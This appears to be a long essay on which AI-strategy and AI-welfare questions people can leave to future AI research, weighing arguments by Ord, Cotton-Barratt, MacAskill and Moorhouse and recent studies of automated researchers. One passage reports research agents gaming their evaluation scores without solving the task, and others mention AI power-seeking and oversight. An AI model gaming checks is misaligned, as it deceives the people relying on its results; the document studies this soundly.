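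This date need not be close to the date of AGI. If AI becomes good at engineering long before it becomes good at strategy, a lot could happen in the early period, and people would have to handle it with little help on strategy. They can defer more questions if AI becomes good at strategy sooner.

The questions that can't wait fall into five clusters:

- **Understanding the early period.** Which abilities will AI gain first? Will the industry shrink to a few companies? Which institutions will fall behind?
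- **Preparing for early challenges.** Could AI seek power before it is superintelligent? Which checks and balances will stop working once AI has a large enough role in society?
- **Looking ahead.** What would leave the world well placed at the end of the period, and which early choices will be hard to reverse?
- **Exploring levers.** Which uses of AI should people speed up or slow down, and what should they automate early?
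- **Clarifying foundations.** How do AI systems reason at present? Which of them are more like entities, and which are more like tools?

The third cluster extends only a moderate distance into the future, for example to the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold. Vaintrob and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably reason backwards from a more distant future to what people should do today.

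For questions about later stages, they reverse the usual burden of proof. A researcher should assume that such a question can wait unless there is a particular reason to think it can't. It isn't enough that the subject is important and that few people have worked on it. In most areas they would still keep some questions:

| Area | Study now | Postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to later legal systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
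| AI safety | Misalignment in early systems; what determines which systems companies build and deploy | How governments could align a superintelligence that arrives in a world much like today's |
| Coups | Coups that are possible soon; how early precedents affect later risks | Defences against coups that need much stronger AI |
| Space | Useful concepts and a rough idea of what may happen next | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |

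Questions that could wait may attract too much attention, partly because they are easier to formalise. A theorist can write down equations for a perfectly rational agent, while next year's AI will be unreliable in ways that are hard to model. Researchers may therefore study the ideal agent and neglect the AI systems that will arrive first.

The table depends on background views that Vaintrob and colleagues say they don't defend. One is that AI will advance without large jumps, which Google DeepMind's researchers also assume. If that assumption is wrong, a coup that seems to need much stronger AI could become possible before anyone has worked on preventing it. The low-effort first look they recommend is partly a hedge against such mistakes.

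### AI welfare, question by question

AI welfare researchers ask whether AI systems could be *moral patients*, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and how people should treat them if so. *Which questions can't we punt* treats the field as mainly a later concern, provided that large numbers of such systems won't exist very soon.

The first question it would not leave to later researchers is which kinds of system should count as moral patients and when they might appear. Most of the other research can wait if such systems are 20 years away, but very little can if they are two years away. A related question is which decisions or trends will be hard to undo.

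It also keeps research on provisional measures, which people can take without knowing whether AI systems have experiences. One such measure might be to store the weights of retired models, so that a later generation could make amends if it turned out to owe them something. Researchers could also prepare for scenarios in which someone has to make an irreversible choice early, with poor information.

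The question of what the public will come to believe about AI feelings can't wait either, because people will form opinions whether or not researchers are ready, and those opinions may affect how society handles other risks from AI. The last question it doesn't leave for later is what exactly the moral patient would be. This question is foundational, since the patient might be a model's weights, one running copy or something else, and until people have better concepts, they may wrongly apply human ones.

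Two more detailed questions can wait. One is which "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model when a company deploys it, would improve the model's welfare. The other is exactly how companies should respond when a model reports on its own condition. Answering them depends on knowing what is good for such a system and when its reports are true, and later researchers may be much better able to find that out.

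The second deferral is riskier than the first, because companies already influence what their models say about themselves. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, companies face commercial pressure from customers who want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, but also find it convenient if their models deny having feelings or say that they like to serve. Training a model to meet either preference could make its reports useless as evidence and shape what the public believes. Researchers can decide later exactly how to respond to such reports, but a provisional rule against training models to give a fixed answer is probably needed now.

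MacAskill and Moorhouse want research now into which rights digital beings should have, partly because they expect few people to take the subject seriously before an intelligence explosion. They also suggest minimum standards, such as requiring that any sentient system be able to express its interests and refuse tasks for good reasons.

Some questions about AI rights are much more urgent than others. If every copy of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. No legislature is about to give AI systems the vote, so that problem can wait. The question of whether an AI agent can make a contract or hold property could come up much sooner, and an early ruling might be hard to reverse.

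### Five reasons not to wait

According to a broader argument for deferral, alignment is the only problem that can't wait, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one would solve the other problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond with five kinds of exception.

Some challenges will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country or an AI company. That group would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

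Precedents are another exception. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Vaintrob and colleagues, by contrast, expect long-lasting deals about space to come after the early period. Both could be right about different questions. The question of how to divide up galaxies can wait, but diplomats drafting a treaty on lunar mining need to know whether it would support later claims to other star systems.

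Time lags also limit what people can defer. Superintelligence might draft a treaty in seconds, but governments could still need years to negotiate it. People learn slowly too. If they remain in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and a minister who first hears about an intelligence explosion once it is under way may not catch up.

The fourth exception covers agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of being first to superintelligence, the winner will control everything, and the value of a share is the square root of its percentage, so the first 20% is worth much more than the last 20%. Without a deal, each country expects 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the winner has to leave the loser 20%, each expects 0.5 × √80 + 0.5 × √20, or about 6.7, so both should want the deal beforehand. Once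 one of them has won, it gets about 8.9 with the deal and 10 without it, so it no longer has a reason to agree.

Such a deal works only if it binds the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that credible promises to share power are very hard to make. They think AI might help with this too. But the negotiators would have to use that help before either side pulled ahead.

Finally, work done now can affect how soon AI can help with research and whether officials can use that help. People can speed this up by, for instance, collecting good data on a subject or writing down well-defined questions for AI to work on. During an intelligence explosion, getting AI help even a few months earlier could add a huge amount of research. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the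 public. Governments can fix their procurement and privacy rules before AI advice becomes vital.

Early choices also partly determine what kind of advice AI gives and who gets it. A company can instruct its models, through their specification, to flatter a politician and serve his or her narrow interests, or to raise objections and refuse. The advice could go only to the leaders of a few AI companies, which would make them hard to hold to account, or to a much wider public, with restrictions on knowledge such as how to design a biological weapon.

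Sometimes people have to act now to leave a question for later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time or without wide approval. This would keep open the question of how to govern such settlements until AI could help people think about it.

They would defer some preparation, for example for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape human preferences, because these technologies will probably come late. They would still like a few people to become experts in them now, since they could affect other challenges.

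### What present work can pass on

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research can still be useful if later AI continues it. When AI systems begin to do alignment research, people can point them to an existing agenda, however incomplete. Without one, people would have to rely more heavily on the AI's own judgment about what matters. This argument holds even if there is no chance that timelines are long.

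But somebody with enough computing power has to follow those directions. One commenter argued that AI companies would assign their automated researchers only to projects their leaders respected, so people with unusual agendas should work on their credibility. Another replied that several companies sell models close to the best available, which outside researchers can use without anyone's approval. That is true only while companies keep selling them, and a large project may need more computing power than an outsider can get.

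A more basic objection is that the agenda may be wrong. A critic of Nesov's post warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in later research, and suggested passing on less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and ways of checking results. The critic also suspected that the argument might be too convenient for people who enjoy long theoretical projects.

Published human work can evidently steer research done by AI, as Nesov hopes and the critic fears. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of Claude agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. For sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the methods the agents proposed followed the approach of a single 2023 paper.

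On two other problems, the agents departed from earlier work and switched to a different kind of training when it scored better. Agents can use a benchmark to correct a bad start, but Nesov's argument is mainly about subjects such as decision theory, where no benchmark exists. In those subjects, a mistaken agenda could mislead AI for much longer.

Failures are worth passing on too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that scientists usually publish what worked and leave out promising ideas that didn't. A theorist who records why an approach failed gives later researchers something useful, even if the whole agenda was a mistake.

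Data on slow processes may be the safest thing to collect now for later researchers. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of following people for decades. AI might analyse those records quickly, but it can't go back and collect them. The same would be true of records of how people's beliefs and habits change as they use AI over several years.

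### Does human understanding add to AI research or multiply it?

The case for deferral assumes that human and AI research are interchangeable. If a problem needs a certain amount of work, AI can do most of it later, and a little human work now hardly matters. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative one. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct AI researchers and judge their results, so what AI achieves depends on how well people understand the subject.

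Suppose human understanding stands at 10 units and AI will later supply 1,000 units of research.

| Model | Progress with 10 units of understanding | With 11 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 1,011 | 0.1% |
| Multiplicative | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% |

As AI supplies more research, today's human work matters less in the additive model, but each unit of human understanding becomes more valuable in the multiplicative model. Under the multiplicative model, expecting more AI research is therefore a reason to study the subject now rather than defer it, as long as the people who understand it are still directing the research when AI arrives.

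A commenter doubted that people would remain the bottleneck in this role for long, and expected the limit to be how safely anyone could use the strongest models. The commenter therefore recommended work on monitoring and other oversight, which would help with everyone's research problems at once. Both of the funder's monitoring programmes are work of this kind. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe scientifically, so nobody can tell whether better oversight has made a stronger model safe enough to use. If that is right, people would need some of the basic understanding first.

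Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They started 30 runs of their Claude agents from these ideas and let the agents in another 30 runs choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the researchers' guidance did little to improve the agents' results.

However, both groups of agents began by reading a survey of published research, nearly all of it by humans. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% when they had it. Each figure comes from a single run, but earlier human research may have helped a good deal even though fresh advice did not.

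Wen and colleagues had found more benefit from direction. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents each given a different, loosely stated direction improved faster and finished with better results than nine given none, which soon converged on a few approaches. But in preliminary tests, the agents did much worse when they had to work from specific ideas Claude had generated in advance, and a fixed sequence of research steps also held them back. The advantage of loose directions may have come from variety rather than human insight, although Chen and colleagues found no benefit when they gave five agents different human ideas.

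Neither experiment tests the multiplicative model where it is most plausible. In both, a computer scored every attempt, so the agents didn't need a person to judge whether an idea had worked. Answers to a question about the moral status of AI have no such score, so someone would have to judge them.

Even where a score exists, people have to check that it measures the right thing. Wen and colleagues' agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a set of math problems, for example, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct and used that instead of the weaker model's supervision. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

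A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post proposed three kinds of work for the time before AI takes over most research. The first is the oversight needed to use AI safely. The second is work that AI won't speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual problems. The third is work on problems where a few years of human effort could make it easier for AI to speed up progress. Finding a reliable way to score answers to a vague question is an example of the third. With such a method for a question about AI welfare, later AI systems could test thousands of answers.

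## How likely is it that AI help will come in time and be good enough?

Leaving a question to later researchers is a bet that AI will help answer it before somebody has to decide. In a comment on *Which questions can't we punt*, Ord worked out how much the uncertainty of that bet should matter.

### The arithmetic of an uncertain bet

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do today, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing noticeable. If the AI work arrives in time, an hour of human work now is worth at most about 1% of what it would otherwise have been worth. With *V* as the value of the hour if no AI work arrives, and *p* as the chance that it does:

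Value of an hour now = (1 − *p*)*V* + 0.01*pV*

At *p* = 0.5, the hour keeps about half its value. At *p* = 0.9 it keeps about 11%, roughly a tenfold cut.

Halving a project's expected value often won't change what someone should work on, because the projects open to one person differ so much in value. Suppose a researcher's best project on a distant question would be worth 30 points without AI help, and their best project on an urgent question is worth 10. A 50% chance of AI help reduces the distant project's value to about 15, so the researcher should stay with it, but a 90% chance reduces it to about 3, so they should switch. Ord concludes that timing is an important factor in choosing a question but shouldn't be used as a filter.

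Ord also asked how a whole field should divide its effort. If each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same benefit (logarithmic returns), the field does best when a topic that AI has a 50% chance of reaching in time gets half as much effort as an equally important topic that AI won't reach in time, and a topic with a 90% chance gets a tenth as much. With 16 researchers and one topic of each kind, ten would work on the topic that AI won't reach, five on the 50% topic and one on the 90% topic. The effort this gives to topics that AI may reach is probably more than the quick first look that the post recommends for questions that can wait, especially if those questions are also more important.

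Ord wasn't sure how best to relax the assumption that AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or none. One way is to add a middle case. Suppose AI is equally likely to do no work, as much as people have done, or 100 times as much. With logarithmic returns, an hour of human work keeps all its value in the first case, half in the second and about 1% in the third, for an average of about 50%.

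### Planning for the futures without help

Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the post, agreed with the mathematics but was sceptical of treating the uncertainty as a discount. Present work on a distant question is useful mainly if AI help does not come in time. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought it might be important to picture those futures specifically and ask how much anyone could change in them. They would probably go significantly worse than futures with timely help, but Cotton-Barratt didn't know whether people have more or less influence over them.

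The reason AI help fails can matter as much as the discount for the chance that it comes. Suppose a researcher values a project at 10 points by imagining a typical future, then discounts it to about 5 because AI help has a 50% chance of coming. If help fails because one company races ahead in secret and ignores outsiders, the project may be worth only 4 points in that future, or about 2 after the discount. If help fails because AI turns out to be bad at strategy, governments may be desperate for human advice, and the project may be worth 20 points in that future, or 10 after the discount.

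Ord accepted that this is technically the right approach, though he wasn't sure how much difference it would make. It is fairly easy once a project has started, because the researcher can write for readers who will have no advanced AI to consult, but harder when someone is still choosing between projects.

Both also saw value in making timely help more likely. Suppose the future has a 60% chance of going well with AI help on strategy and a 40% chance without it. Raising the chance of help from 50% to 55% then raises the overall chance of a good future by one percentage point. Research aimed only at futures without help would have to raise their chance of going well from 40% to 42% to do as much good.

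### Can anyone be 90% sure?

Ord thought it would be hard to be more than 90% confident that a large amount of AI analysis will arrive before a key question has to be answered. People outside the AI companies might not have the tools. They might need the analysis early, since other people take time to absorb new ideas. Or AI might become good at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual and philosophical work.

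If each of these three things has an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance that all three go well is only 51%. For the combined chance to reach 90%, each would need a chance of about 96.5%. The three are probably linked, since a society that shares its AI tools widely may also consult them early, and that would make the combined chance somewhat higher.

Cotton-Barratt doubted that 90% was so hard to reach. In something like a technological singularity, many areas would progress enormously, and some of the things people eventually want to do will be far harder than others. People may not get good strategic advice as soon as it becomes possible, but they probably will by the time it has become very easy. Cotton-Barratt compared this to a prediction, made before the industrial revolution, that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went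 to the moon.

The prediction would have been right, but people had about two centuries to build that capacity. An intelligence explosion might allow a few years, and the engineers might be ahead of the strategists. The analogy works best for decisions that depend on a long chain of earlier inventions, such as how to divide up galaxies, where 90% seems reasonable. It is much weaker for the legal status of AI agents, which a court might have to consider next year.

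Cotton-Barratt treats timely help as the default, partly because present or near-term AI could power tools for strategic thinking and many people will want to build them. But Cotton-Barratt wouldn't rely on it entirely, and proposed committing a share of the field's effort to that view. In practice, Cotton-Barratt and Ord are closer than their argument over 90% suggests, since Ord's division of labour also puts most of the work into questions that AI won't reach in time.

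### What AI can already prove

The best evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This question, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. Any 2024 prediction that AI would be of little use to researchers for decades was wrong about these subjects.

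A computer has checked these proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers can therefore know that the result is correct without trusting the AI or following its argument. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

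Easy checking also helps AI find the answer. If 10,000 agents produce 9,999 failures and one proof, the checker can discard the failures with almost no effort. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes this point about mathematics and program search, where methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems open for decades. But in biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

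Ord has pointed out that reinforcement learning improves a limited set of skills, those that have verifiable results and that the AI industry cares enough about to train. Benchmark scores have therefore become a poorer guide to how well AI does at other tasks. For example, a model that solves a 50-year-old algebra problem might be only a little better than its predecessor at judging whether a treaty will hold.

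Even mathematicians need judgment to decide whether a proof is interesting, because a checker can't tell them. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of Paul Erdős's problems about primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which none divides another), Jared Lichtman called the proof one from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs. Lichtman had spent four years on a related conjecture, and few other people could have judged the proof with as much authority.

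### Questions that have no checker

The questions people most want to defer are in strategy and ethics, where no program can check the answers. Forecasting is an intermediate case. Researchers can score a forecast about next month within weeks and train a model on thousands of such scores, but they won't learn whether a forecast about 2040 was right until after the decisions that depended on it. Strategy is harder to check because nobody can see what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. Ethics is harder again because no later event can settle the question.

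One substitute is to ask experts. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gave scientists a set of hypotheses related to one of their own papers, some taken from the paper and some proposed by AI. The scientists judged how new each hypothesis was, how feasible it would be to test and how likely it was to be true. Policy researchers could test AI on strategy in the same way, by rating proposals without knowing who wrote them. This would show whether AI can match what experts already respect. But if the experts share a mistake, they may rate an AI that repeats it above one that corrects it.

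Readers who trust a weak review of AI's work can be misled more often than not. Suppose AI writes 100 strategy memos, of which 20 are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The reviewer would accept 18 good memos and 24 bad ones. Having AI write 1,000 memos wouldn't improve that ratio, because the reviewer would accept 180 good ones and 240 bad ones. If the reviewer accepted only 3% of the bad ones, the original 100 would yield 18 good memos and two or three bad ones.

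In this example, better checking does far more good than more research. AI could also multiply strategy research by 100, which would count as help in Ord's calculation, and still leave decision-makers no better informed. *Which questions can't we punt* itself raises the question of how to make sure that early AI systems help with research instead of burying people in "convincing-seeming slop". A minister may act on a bad memo if there is no checker to reject it, as there is for false proofs in mathematics.

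The post also suggests that AI may learn to do strategy research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. If so, clarifying concepts now, such as what kind of thing an AI system is, would improve the AI's work for some time afterwards. A reader was sceptical because such work seems slowest to do and hardest to evaluate. Those are good reasons to doubt that any particular project will succeed, but they are also reasons to expect AI to take over this work late.

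### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists who use AI every day are already reaching the limits of what they can check. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

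The two results are consistent. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and has the staff and equipment to test ten. AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 20 but raises the number it can test only to 12. The backlog grows by eight hypotheses a month, and the number of discoveries rises by 20% instead of 100%, assuming the new ideas are as good as the old ones. Further help with ideas would only lengthen the backlog, though a laboratory that could pick the most promising hypotheses to test would do somewhat better.

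About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall gives the example of a predicted protein function, which somebody has to test in a living system. Hall warns that the survey recruited people through online panels and may include too many frequent users of AI.

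Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. In an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that the amount of time spent checking was one of the most surprising findings, and that better models wouldn't eliminate it. Codreanu also acknowledged that the study hadn't measured the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. If many are poor, a longer backlog mostly creates extra work for whoever has to sort it.

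Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimated how far AI could speed up research, using about 207,000 sessions in which people used Claude for science. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), it found that AI used to its full ability could take over between 27% and 52% of the researchers' hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. If the AI did that 38% instantly and the researchers spent the time on further studies, they would finish about 61% more of them:

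Increase in output = 1 / (1 − 0.38) = 1.61 times

By the same formula, output would rise a hundredfold only if people spent just 1% of their present hours on each study. *Which questions can't we punt* uses that level of output to mark the end of the early period. Anthropic estimated a 16-fold increase for fully automated research. That figure covers all of science, and strategy research could speed up more because it needs no laboratories. But if every memo still needs an hour of an expert's attention, the supply of experts will limit the speedup.

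Scientists may also be using AI on the wrong problems. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they call hardest. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it had made research in their field more ambitious. AI strategy researchers already tend to prefer questions that are easy to formalise, and letting AI choose their questions could strengthen that tendency.

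All of these figures describe AI as scientists used it in 2026. Because the tools are improving fast, the figures are better evidence of where the next bottleneck will be than of how long it will last.

### Who has the tools, and who listens to them

The strongest models may not be available to the people who need strategic advice. 新智元 reports that Anthropic finished training an internal model in October 2026 and that employees who tried it reported a 12-fold rise in productivity. Outsiders can't use this model. The true gain may be much smaller than employees reported, because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

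James Tillman wrote for Forethought in November 2026 that some models now keep getting better results as they use more computing on a task, even far beyond the most they used per task in training. Two people with the same model may therefore get answers of very different quality, depending on how much each can pay. A funder who wants independent groups to have good AI advice in 2029 may have to budget for computing as well as salaries.

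Researchers with access to AI also need the skill to use it well. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work but only 27% felt adequately trained. Just 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests. They sensibly did so more often when a request required more expertise, and some presumably checked the other answers themselves.

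Decision-makers could ignore good advice from AI. *Which questions can't we punt* says that not everyone is likely to defer quickly to AI on strategy, and suggests that the ideas and alliances people form in the early period may therefore last well beyond it. Officials have good reason to hesitate over a system that nobody can check, but the longer they hesitate, the fewer questions can be left until AI can help.

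Trusting bad advice would be worse. AI models already out-argue champion debaters, so a memo's persuasiveness is weak evidence that it is correct. Companies also have a commercial interest in what their models recommend about AI policy. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and warns that peer review will need help to keep functioning. Most strategy memos get no such review before they reach whoever asked for them.

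One reader of *Which questions can't we punt* suggested doing some work even on questions that can wait, because it teaches people what good work on them looks like, just as managers find it easier to hire for jobs they know how to do. On Ord's figures, one of the 16 researchers would be working on the 90% topic anyway. That person could spend part of the time collecting convincing mistakes, so that whoever later reads the AI's answers can check them against those mistakes.
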